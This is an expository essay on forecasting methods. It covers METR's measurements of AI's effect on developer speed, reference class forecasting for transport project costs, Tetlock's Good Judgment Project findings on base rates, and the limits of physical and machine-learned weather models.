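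The results are easiest to compare for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

- The developers predicted 76 minutes with AI.
- Economists predicted 61 minutes, and machine-learning experts 62.
- The measured time was 119 minutes.
- Afterwards, the developers believed it had been 80 minutes.

Like the thesis students, the developers were good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they misjudged the tool's effect, and weeks of using it barely changed their minds. Programmers can learn little about this effect from ordinary work, because they don't do the same task both with and without AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They may have remembered how quickly the AI produced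 code better than the time they spent fixing it.

A forecaster who set aside the inside view and used published results as a reference class would have been wrong too. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21 to 56 per cent faster, but they were a poor match for the trial. They used small, self-contained exercises, such as writing a basic web server, while the projects in the trial averaged over a million lines of code.

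The 19 per cent slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent. In a note on how it communicates surprising results, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

A follow-up by METR (2026) supported that caution. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, starting in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 newcomers were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

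METR regards both figures as unreliable and probably too low, because people who benefited most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any job that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off as well. METR concluded that developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it could not tell from its data by how much.

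The follow-up changed the likely direction of the effect but did not remove the doubts about people's own estimates. METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, and their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median answers for how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been correcting for a known bias, or overcorrecting.

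METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes an experiment that gave every participant an AI model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without one. Each participant had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This comparison measures the gain from a better model rather than the gain over working without AI.

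### How reference class forecasting works

Governments also face the planning fallacy, with far more money at stake, but they usually have better records of past projects than students, who rely on memory. Flyvbjerg turned Kahneman and Tversky's proposal into a budgeting procedure called reference class forecasting, which needs the estimated and final costs of many finished projects. His *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes its first use on a real project, a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

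1. **Choose the class.** For the tram, it consisted of 46 railway, metro and light-rail projects.
2. **Build the distribution of overruns.** An overrun is the final cost minus the estimate, as a percentage of the estimate. The analyst sorts the past projects from the smallest overrun to the largest.
3. **Choose an acceptable risk of overrun.** A government with many projects can accept a 50 per cent chance on each, because the overruns and savings partly cancel out. A city building one tram line may want no more than 20 per cent.
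4. **Add the uplift.** The uplift is the percentage that would have been enough for the chosen share of past projects. For a 20 per cent risk, it is the overrun that 80 per cent of them stayed below.

Reference class forecasting corrects the engineers' estimate instead of replacing it. It compares projects by percentage overrun, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested for dissimilar projects, so a short tram line and a long one can share a class.

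Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI worked out uplifts for the UK's Department for Transport in 2004, in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*:

| Acceptable chance of overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 40% | 24% | 45% | 26% |
| 30% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

The Edinburgh promoters had a base estimate of £255 million and had added about 25 per cent for contingencies, for a total of roughly £320 million. The rail column gives

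50 per cent risk: £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million
20 per cent risk: £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million

By this record, the promoters' budget was more likely than not to be too small. Edinburgh opened a single tram line in 2014, shorter than planned and combining parts of two proposed routes. It cost £776 million, 42 per cent over its £545 million budget. The route and the budget had both changed by then, so the overrun is only a rough test of the forecast.

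The table is less precise than it looks, because only about nine of the 46 rail projects lie beyond the 20 per cent mark, and four or five beyond the 10 per cent mark. Adding one more railway with a very large overrun could noticeably change the last row.

Lovallo said on McKinsey's podcast that UK transport projects have to use a reference class. The UK's transport department has since published updated evidence, from 2020, by Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy that Flyvbjerg co-founded. The department's appraisal guidance bases the uplift added to an estimate on project type and planning stage, with larger uplifts for earlier estimates. Lovallo advises that everyone involved, including the top decision maker, should agree on the class before seeing the answer, because it is easy to swap out cases afterwards until they like the number.

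### Tests against simulation and expert estimates

Project managers can also simulate a project with the Monte Carlo method. A computer draws a random duration and cost for each activity from a range the planners supply, works out the project's total duration and cost, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible outcomes. Another standard method, earned value management, compares the work done so far with the money spent and extrapolates the trend. If half the work has used 60 per cent of the budget, the projected final cost is 120 per cent of the budget.

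Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared these methods with reference class forecasting on data from real projects. The reference class gave the best forecasts of both cost and duration. A likely reason is that the Monte Carlo method takes its ranges from the same people who made the plan. If they all believe the foundations will take eight to ten weeks, but the job usually takes fourteen, every run of the simulation will repeat their mistake.

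How much a reference class improves a forecast depends on how the class is chosen. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, interviewed 76 project managers about what makes projects similar, such as industry or size, and tested their answers on 52 real projects. On average, reference class forecasting improved duration forecasts by 4.3 percentage points and cost forecasts by 2.6. Duration forecasts improved by 2.2 points when projects were grouped by one property, 6.9 with five, and 6.6 with six. Each added property makes the class more similar to the project but also smaller, and a fuller version of the paper, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), addresses the same trade-off.

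Servranckx and colleagues also tried an uplift that accounted for how widely past errors varied. It made forecasts worse than no uplift, by 6.4 points for duration and 4.1 for cost, probably because it overcorrected. In the UK table, a budget with only a 20 per cent chance of overrun is likewise meant to be too high most of the time. That makes it a sensible reserve, but anyone who wants an accurate forecast should use the 50 per cent row.

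Investors have the same trouble with their own deals. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a private-equity team forecast the return on a current investment by tracing its path from start to finish. The median forecast was about 50 per cent. The team then listed similar investments with their average returns, and its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The exercise showed that the team's beliefs were inconsistent, but not what the investment would eventually earn. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) studied private-equity decisions more formally and found that a reference class of analogies did better than the few analogies that came to the investor's mind.

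Lovallo and colleagues' second test, on film revenues, combined the lookup with details of the case. Members of the public, rewarded with free cinema tickets, saw a film's poster and a line or two about it and rated its similarity to each of about 40 others. The forecasts gave more weight to the films rated most similar, and they were better than those of ordinary regression models. Lovallo told McKinsey that the average error was 25 per cent when the ratings were added to the usual predictors, such as budget. A studio head admitted to him that the studio's own average error was 100 per cent. He gave that figure off the cuff, and his example, a film expected to make $100 million that makes $50 million or $150 million, implies an error of only 50 per cent. Even so, the ratings would have cut the error a good deal.

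The studio head turned down Lovallo's offer of help. He would be in the job for only a few years, and he didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

### Understatement, disputed data and uplifts that get spent

A reference class corrects honest mistakes, but some low estimates may be deliberate. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. On average, rail projects cost 45 per cent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent and roads 20 per cent. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that forecasters making honest errors would have learned from them in that time, so the best explanation was that promoters understate costs to win approval.

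If they are right, promoters have a reason to lower their estimates to offset a published uplift. A promoter who wants a total of £100 million and knows that the reviewer will add 57 per cent can submit an estimate of £64 million. Flyvbjerg accepts that deception needs a different treatment from optimism, with independent reviews and financial penalties for promoters whose estimates prove badly wrong. Students predicting when they would finish their theses had nobody to deceive and still underestimated by three weeks, so planners are probably optimistic too.

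Projects can also overrun without optimism or lies. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) pointed out that governments tend to approve projects that look cheap for what they offer, and some of those look cheap only because of an error in the estimate. The approved projects will then overrun on average, even if the estimates for all the proposals were unbiased. An uplift based on approved projects corrects for this too, as long as the government keeps choosing projects the same way.

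In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui dispute the data on overruns. They object to measuring an overrun from an early budget, drawn up before the design is settled. Projects change after that, often for good reasons, and if a station gains two platforms, some of the extra money has bought a larger station. They prefer to measure from the contract award. If a railway has a budget of £200 million when the government decides to build it, a contract price of £260 million and a final cost of £290 million, its overrun is 45 per cent measured from the budget and less than 12 per cent measured from the contract price.

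Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They defended measuring overruns from the decision to build, and accused their critics of mixing baselines and leaving out valid data. They agreed that changes of scope and complicated ground conditions come before many overruns, but argued that the root cause is biased judgment, because planners know such things happen and keep failing to allow for them.

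Forecasters can set aside much of this dispute. A government deciding whether to build needs to know how far costs tend to rise from that moment, whatever the reason. But an uplift is valid only for estimates made at the same stage as those in the reference class. Adding 57 per cent to a signed contract price would make the budget far too high, so the UK is right to vary the uplift by stage.

The last objection is that a bigger budget leads to more spending. Contractors who know about a £145 million uplift on a £255 million tram line can find uses for it, and the final cost then seems to confirm the forecast. Buehler and colleagues' tutorial students did something similar with time. On work that took about an hour, those with a one-week deadline finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with a two-week deadline finished after 9.1. A funder can limit this by holding back part of the money.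 In Edinburgh, the team could have worked to the £357 million budget while the city held the other £43 million and released it only for costs the team could justify.

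## Do the best human forecasters start from base rates?

Transport planners can look up the final costs of hundreds of finished projects. Someone predicting whether a government will fall or a country will test a missile has no such table, and may feel that the case is unique. The most accurate forecasters of world events still seem to use base rates more than other people do. Most of the evidence comes from Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, and it shows this correlation more clearly than it shows that using base rates improves accuracy.

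### Experts against simple rules

Tetlock spent almost 20 years on the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes a typical question as having three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Each expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. The study collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014).

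*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. The theory-driven hedgehogs did worse than both. The more eclectic foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the rule, though not by much. Formal statistical models did better than everyone. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, identifies these models as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities.

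Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, took the success of the models and the simple rules as strong evidence for the outside view. That inference depends on whether extrapolation counts as an outside view, and Tetlock himself had classed it as an inside view in 2002. The safer conclusion is that the average expert's detailed knowledge added more error than information, as the first planner's simulations of the school did. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and their individual results would not be public.

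### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament. Five university-based teams submitted daily probability forecasts on 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score. Tetlock and Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online and won.

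The project's best combined forecasts beat the simple average of a control group by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that recruiting better forecasters, training them, and having them work together in teams or markets each improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and that better ways of combining many people's forecasts improved it by another 35 per cent.

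Each year the project took the top 2 per cent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams of about twelve for the following year. As a group they did not regress to the mean, although some experts had put their success down to luck and predicted that they would. According to Kokotajlo, about 70 per cent kept the title each year, and the year-to-year correlation in accuracy across all forecasters was 0.65.

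Those two figures don't quite fit together. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.65, only about a quarter of the top 2 per cent would still be there a year later. The elite teams, whose members shared information and questioned each other's reasoning, probably account for some of the difference, so a superforecaster's record reflects the team as well as the person.

### An hour of training

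The project also ran a randomised training trial. Mellers and colleagues analysed its first two years, and Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported all four in *Developing expert political judgment*. The training never took more than an hour, and volunteers who returned the next year stayed in the same group. The scores below are again Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Year | No training | Training | Improvement |
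|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 6 to 11 per cent, slightly less than the second year's figure. Someone who is 73 per cent sure of every answer, and right that often, scores 0.39, and at 78 per cent the score is 0.34. An hour's reading in the second year improved scores by about that much.

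By the third year the module had ten steps, six on reasoning about probability and four on politics. The comparison-class step was to find reference classes and work out their base rates. To predict whether a prime minister would leave office by December, for example, a forecaster might count how many prime ministers in a similar position had left within the same number of months.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which steps they had used in explaining a forecast. Chang and colleagues compared the scores associated with each step. The scores are relative to other people's on the same question, and lower is better.

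| Step ticked | Explanations | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Choosing how much effort a question deserves | 330 | 0.26 |
| Powerful people and what they want | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunting for information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards and accidents | 400 | 0.40 |
| Updating the forecast | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Rules and habits of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
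| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Reviewing past forecasts | 88 | 1.04 |
| No step ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Using a comparison class was the only step with a statistically significant link to better forecasts, but fewer than one in ten of the trained group's 6,714 explanations included one. Considering other perspectives and reviewing past forecasts were linked to significantly worse scores, though the result for reviews may arise because people mostly review a forecast after it has gone wrong.

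Kokotajlo wondered whether the result for comparison classes has a similar explanation, because questions with a good reference class may be easier. Scoring people against others on the same question removes much of that worry, but careful people may still both report using a comparison class and forecast well for other reasons.

Random assignment avoids that problem in the trial itself, but it can't show which lesson in the bundle helped. In the first year, the scenario group, whose module did not teach comparison classes, improved as much as the probability group, although Mellers and colleagues had ranked probability training higher. Chang and colleagues counted only people who had answered more than 30 questions, which left 152 untrained forecasters that year but only 119 and 113 in the two trained groups. If the modules discouraged some weaker forecasters from answering that many questions,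 their absence explains part of the gain.

### What forecasters wrote

A ticked box is weak evidence of how someone reasoned. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, by Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, examined forecasters' written explanations instead. In one example, from 2019, forecasters were asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile between 20 June and 30 September. One argued that its leader, Kim Jong Un, does dramatic things when he feels ignored. Another pointed out that the last such launch had been in 2017. The first forecaster was running a small simulation of Kim's behaviour, while the second had taken a first step towards a base rate.

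To measure this in tens of thousands of explanations, Karvetski and colleagues trained a program on 200 of them, one with a comparison class and one without for each of 100 questions. The program learned which words were typical of comparison classes, such as "last", "year" and "average". It then estimated the probability that each of the other explanations used a comparison class. These estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings, so the measure is rough.

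They applied the program to two collections:

- **A 2019 tournament:** 27,507 explanations by 485 paid online workers. The correlation between a person's average comparison-class score and accuracy was 0.18.
- **The Good Judgment Project:** 69,263 explanations from its four years. The correlation was 0.32, the highest for any feature of the writing that they measured.

The boxes forecasters ticked in the fourth year predicted accuracy less well than the program did (correlations of 0.15 and 0.33). The two measures agreed only weakly (0.29), so many people who thought they had used a comparison class probably either hadn't written one down or had written one that the program missed.

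Superforecasters used comparison classes only a little more than other trained people in teams. In the fourth year, their explanations averaged 83 words, compared with 54 for ordinary trained teams and 28 for untrained people working alone. With those lengths, Karvetski and colleagues' regression gives average comparison-class scores of roughly 0.31, 0.26 and 0.20, though its published coefficients are heavily rounded. About half of the gap between superforecasters and ordinary trained teams comes from superforecasters writing more.

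The superforecasters' explanations also weighed opposing considerations more often, cited more sources, quoted more and focused less on the future. Among the online workers, weighing opposing considerations predicted accuracy slightly better than using comparison classes did (0.20 versus 0.18).

This evidence is all correlational. Diligent forecasters read more, write more, mention more past cases and also forecast better, so looking up a comparison class may be only one sign of diligence. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. A direct test would teach one randomly chosen group to look up comparison classes and nothing else. Chang and colleagues recommended testing each step separately.

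### From a base rate to a forecast

Kokotajlo summarises the method Tetlock recommends, based on how superforecasters work. They break a hard question into parts, estimate each part from a reference class if they can, and then adjust cautiously for the details of the case. They also look for other people's views and often average the results from several reference classes. They then revise as news arrives, usually a little and occasionally a lot. Starting with the base rate limits vivid details to adjusting the estimate, whereas a forecaster who starts with those details may never consider the base rate.

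The North Korean missile question shows how a base rate can be calculated. Suppose a forecaster on 20 June 2019 divides the recent past into quarters, since the question covers a little over three months. She counts at least one such launch in all eight quarters of 2016 and 2017 and none in the six quarters since. The base rate over all 14 quarters is 8/14, or 57 per cent.

Over the last six quarters, when Kim was negotiating with the United States, the rate is zero. Six quarters are too few to justify a forecast of zero, so she adds one imaginary quarter with a launch and one without, which gives 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. The recent quarters seem more like the present, so she gives them three quarters of the weight:

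0.75 × 12.5% + 0.25 × 57% = 24%

On 30 June, Donald Trump and Kim meet at the border between the two Koreas. To update, she turns her probability into odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the news would be if a launch were coming, divided by how probable it would be if not. She judges that the meeting would be half as likely if a launch were coming:

Odds before: 0.24 ÷ 0.76 = 0.316
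Odds after: 0.316 × 0.5 = 0.158
Probability: 0.158 ÷ 1.158 = 14%

Each day without a launch also lowers the probability. If the risk is the same every day, a 14 per cent chance over 92 days falls to 1 − 0.86^(67/92), or 10 per cent, when 67 days remain. On 25 July North Korea fires two short-range missiles. She thinks this is 1.5 times as likely if a longer-range launch is coming as it is if none is coming.

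| Date | Reason for the change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | Two base rates, averaged | 24% |
| 30 June | Trump and Kim meet | 14% |
| 25 July | Nearly four more weeks without a launch | 10% |
| 25 July | Short-range missiles | 14% |
| 31 August | Five more weeks without a launch | 7% |

North Korea launched no medium-range missile before the deadline. Her Brier score, averaged over every day the question was open, was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would have been 0.06 if she had stayed at 24 per cent. Someone who thought about Kim's need for attention and said 70 per cent throughout would have scored 0.49.

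But North Korea did test a medium-range missile on 2 October, two days after the deadline. If it had done so three days earlier, she would have scored about 0.76 and the person who said 70 per cent would have scored 0.09, so her method can only be judged over many questions.

The likelihood ratios are her own judgments, and she uses the inside view to make them. Tournament data suggest that revising forecasts helps. In all four years of Chang and colleagues' study, people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, even after controlling for training and cognitive ability. Trained people revised more often than untrained people (4.3 forecasts per question against 1.9 in the third year), so the training may have worked partly by getting people to revise more. Tetlock and colleagues reported that when forecasters revised by the wrong amount, moving too little was a bigger problem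 than moving too much.

### Specialists and 25-year forecasts

Tetlock's early research also included a few questions about much longer periods, and he could not score the last of them until 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes these questions, which were about things that change slowly, chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also made forecasts about 40 possible border changes and secessions.

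The researchers compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated forecasters and with two simple baselines. The no-change forecast gave every event a probability of zero. The base-rate forecast gave every country or border the frequency with which such events turned out to happen over that period, a figure that nobody could have known in advance. These are average Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 1:

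| | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

People beat the base rate on both nuclear weapons and borders at 10 and 25 years, even though the base rate had an unfair advantage. Specialists did best on nuclear weapons. They gave countries that went nuclear within 25 years an average probability of 72 per cent, compared with 52 per cent from generalists, and they also raised fewer false alarms. Specialist knowledge made no difference on borders.

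The base rate in this test was crude, because it gave Sweden the same chance of declaring nuclear weapons as Pakistan. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a few yes-or-no questions could reproduce much of the specialists' skill. Does the country have an active weapons programme? Does it feel its existence is threatened? Could allies reassure it, or could outsiders pressure or pay it to stop? Sorting countries by the answers would narrow the reference class, so the specialists' lead may owe as much to knowing which class a country belongs in as to simulating what its leaders will do.

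Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10 per cent or more gave lower figures for longer periods than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists' forecasts came closest to the formula.

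The specialists' success rests on little data. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, spending about a minute on each country, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their status. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5 per cent on average, and the generalists at 13 per cent. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, and a single attack could have reversed the ranking. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about threats to humanity's survival.

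## What does weather forecasting show about the limits of simulation?

Weather forecasts give researchers thousands of outcomes a day, compared with a handful in 25 years for nuclear forecasts, so meteorologists can measure how far ahead simulation still beats a reference class. Their reference class is climatology, the long-run record for a place and date. If it rained in a town on 1 March in 9 of the last 30 years, the climatological forecast for that date is a 30 per cent chance of rain.

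A weather forecast has skill if it scores better than climatology. Forecasters use the Brier score for yes-or-no events and the continuous ranked probability score for quantities such as temperature. The second score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether it will be warmer than 10 degrees, warmer than 10.1 degrees, and so on.

### How a physical simulation steps forward

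The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the world's leading physical weather models. The model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each. It uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new state. A 15-day forecast takes thousands of steps.

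ECMWF estimates the starting state by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft with its previous short forecast, which fills the gaps. The estimate always contains errors, so ECMWF runs the model many times from slightly different starting states. These runs form an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs predict rain in a town on Friday, the forecast is a 30 per cent chance of rain. ECMWF (2025) listed an ensemble of 50 runs, produced four times a day on a grid with points 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels.

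### Why small errors grow

Differences between two nearly identical atmospheres grow over time. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz compared ECMWF's forecasts for the same day made different numbers of days ahead, and found that small errors doubled in about two days.

If a forecast's starting temperatures are wrong by a quarter of a degree and the error doubles every two days, it reaches 4 degrees after eight days. Suppose that is also how far the temperature on a given date typically lies from its average. Halving the starting error delays this point by only two days. Real errors grow more slowly as they approach the size of ordinary weather variation, so forecasts stay useful for longer than this calculation implies.

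Better measurement also has diminishing returns, because errors in small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. If the first halving of the error extends the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day, and so on, all the halvings together can't extend it by more than four days. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) recounts how Lorenz concluded in 1969 that such a limit exists and estimated it at 16.8 days for one version of his model.

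### How an ensemble returns to climatology

In the example above, always forecasting the average gives a mean squared error of 4² = 16, as it did for the schools. A run that has lost all trace of its starting state amounts to a random day from the same climate. Its own variance adds to that of the real weather, giving an error of 32, or twice the variance of climatology. Before that point, if ρ is the correlation between a run and the real weather,

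squared error of one run = 2 × (1 − ρ) × 16

A single run therefore does worse than climatology once ρ falls below 0.5, even though it still contains information. Averaging the runs recovers that information, because their differences largely cancel out and leave what the starting state still determines. If the model is good enough for the real weather to behave like one more run,

squared error of the average of 50 runs = (1 − ρ) × 16 × (1 + 1/50)

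| Correlation ρ | One run | Average of 50 runs | Climatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 22.4 | 11.4 | 16 |
| 0 | 32 | 16.3 | 16 |

As a good ensemble forecasts further ahead, its runs spread out until they cover the same range as past years, and their average moves towards the climatological one, so the forecast needs no separate shrinkage. But if the model's summers are a degree too warm, the runs drift to the wrong average and can do worse than climatology. Buizza and Leutbecher therefore corrected the forecasts for the model's past errors at the same place, season and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).

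### How far ahead simulation wins

With that correction, Buizza and Leutbecher found that ECMWF's ensemble could predict conditions at one place and moment with detectable skill up to 16 to 23 days ahead, depending on the variable. Averages over larger areas or longer periods stayed predictable for considerably longer. It is harder, for example, to forecast that Wednesday the 24th will be wet than that the last week of the month will be wetter than usual.

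The forecasts lose most of their value well before the end of the period they cover. ECMWF reported that in 2024 its ensemble's skill for temperatures about 1.5 km above Europe stayed above 25 per cent for just over ten days. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that skill for daily rainfall outside the tropics falls to about 10 per cent after a week.

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) describes a live competition in which 42 teams used machine learning to forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead. Only five models beat climatology at both ranges between September and November 2025, and seven did so over the following winter. ECMWF (2026) reported that more models did so later in the year. So simulation still has a small advantage at three to four weeks, mostly for averages.

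Weather may be predictable further ahead than present forecasts reach. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, took GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather, and adjusted the starting states of its forecasts for 2020 until they matched what had happened. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained skilful for more than 30 days. But finding those starting states required knowing the outcome, and nobody has shown how to find them in advance. The same starting states cut the errors of another model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, by at most 21 per cent, so some of the adjustment was compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

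### Why matching past days failed

Forecasters could try a much narrower reference class than climatology by looking at what followed past days when the atmosphere resembled today's. Meteorologists call such days analogues. Lorenz (1969), in *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues*, searched for them to study how errors grow.

*An Analytic Study of the Predictability* used five years of data at three heights to compare each state of the atmosphere with states from the same time of year in other years. None of the more than 400,000 pairs was a good match, and even the closest pair differed by more than half as much as the average pair. *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?* (Van Den Dool, 1994) calculated that, over an area the size of the Northern Hemisphere, two states that match to within measurement error would occur about once in 10³⁰ years,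 while the universe is about 10¹⁰ years old.

The wait is so long because every extra feature multiplies it. A result called Kac's lemma, which *The prediction of future from the past* applies to this problem, states that the average time before a system returns to a given condition is 1 divided by the share of time it spends there. Suppose today's weather has a number of independent features, each of which matches on one day in ten:

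1 feature: a match every 10 days
3 features: every 1,000 days, or about 3 years
10 features: every 10 billion days, or about 27 million years
33 features: every 10³³ days, or about 3 × 10³⁰ years

A reference class can therefore be too small to use, even with excellent records. Matching fewer features gives more past days, but those days then differ in ways that matter. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government's climate site, describes this problem for El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. The six past cases that best matched the current one then developed very differently. Climatology avoids empty classes by matching only the place and date, which leaves plenty of past days but ignores a storm 500 km away and moving closer.

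### Models that learn from past weather

Since about 2022, models trained on past weather have overtaken physical models on most ordinary measures. They usually learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather since 1940, which combines past measurements with a physical model. GraphCast uses the weather now and six hours ago to predict conditions six hours ahead, then feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. It is therefore a world model producing a rollout, and its errors can compound.

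The weather record is far too short for finding matching days, but it is long enough to train a model to predict single steps. ERA5 for 1979 to 2017 contains about 57,000 six-hour steps at more than a million grid points. Data from neighbouring points are largely redundant, but what happens to a patch of air over six hours depends mostly on its surroundings, and many similar patches have occurred somewhere before. A learned model can combine familiar patches into a global pattern that has never occurred.

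ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors are typically 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physical model's for forecasts up to about two weeks ahead. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports a gain of 10 to 15 per cent for temperature near the ground, which equals at least a decade of earlier progress, since the physical model had improved by about 1 per cent a year.

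The lead is smaller at longer range. Schloer and Tietsche (2026) found in *AIFS-SUBS* that a version of AIFS for weeks two to six matched the physical ensemble's skill while using about 200 times less energy. MicroDuet, which uses machine learning to correct the physical model's forecasts, was the consistent winner in the competition. Talib and colleagues found that it significantly beat the uncorrected physical model for every variable at both ranges, while the best purely learned model did so mainly for rainfall. Like Flyvbjerg's uplift, MicroDuet keeps the simulation and adjusts it for the errors of similar past simulations.

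Learned weather models still depend on physics-based ones. Most start from a physics-based system's estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and they learned from data that a physics-based model helped produce.

### Storms and records outside the training data

Physical equations still apply to a storm stronger than any on record, but a learned model has no such storm in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of this gap in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025) by training versions of FourCastNet, a learned model, on data without category 3 to 5 cyclones. The model could not then accurately forecast category 5 storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there because it had learned from storms in other basins.

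Something similar may explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that it could do so because similar weather systems had occurred in other regions.

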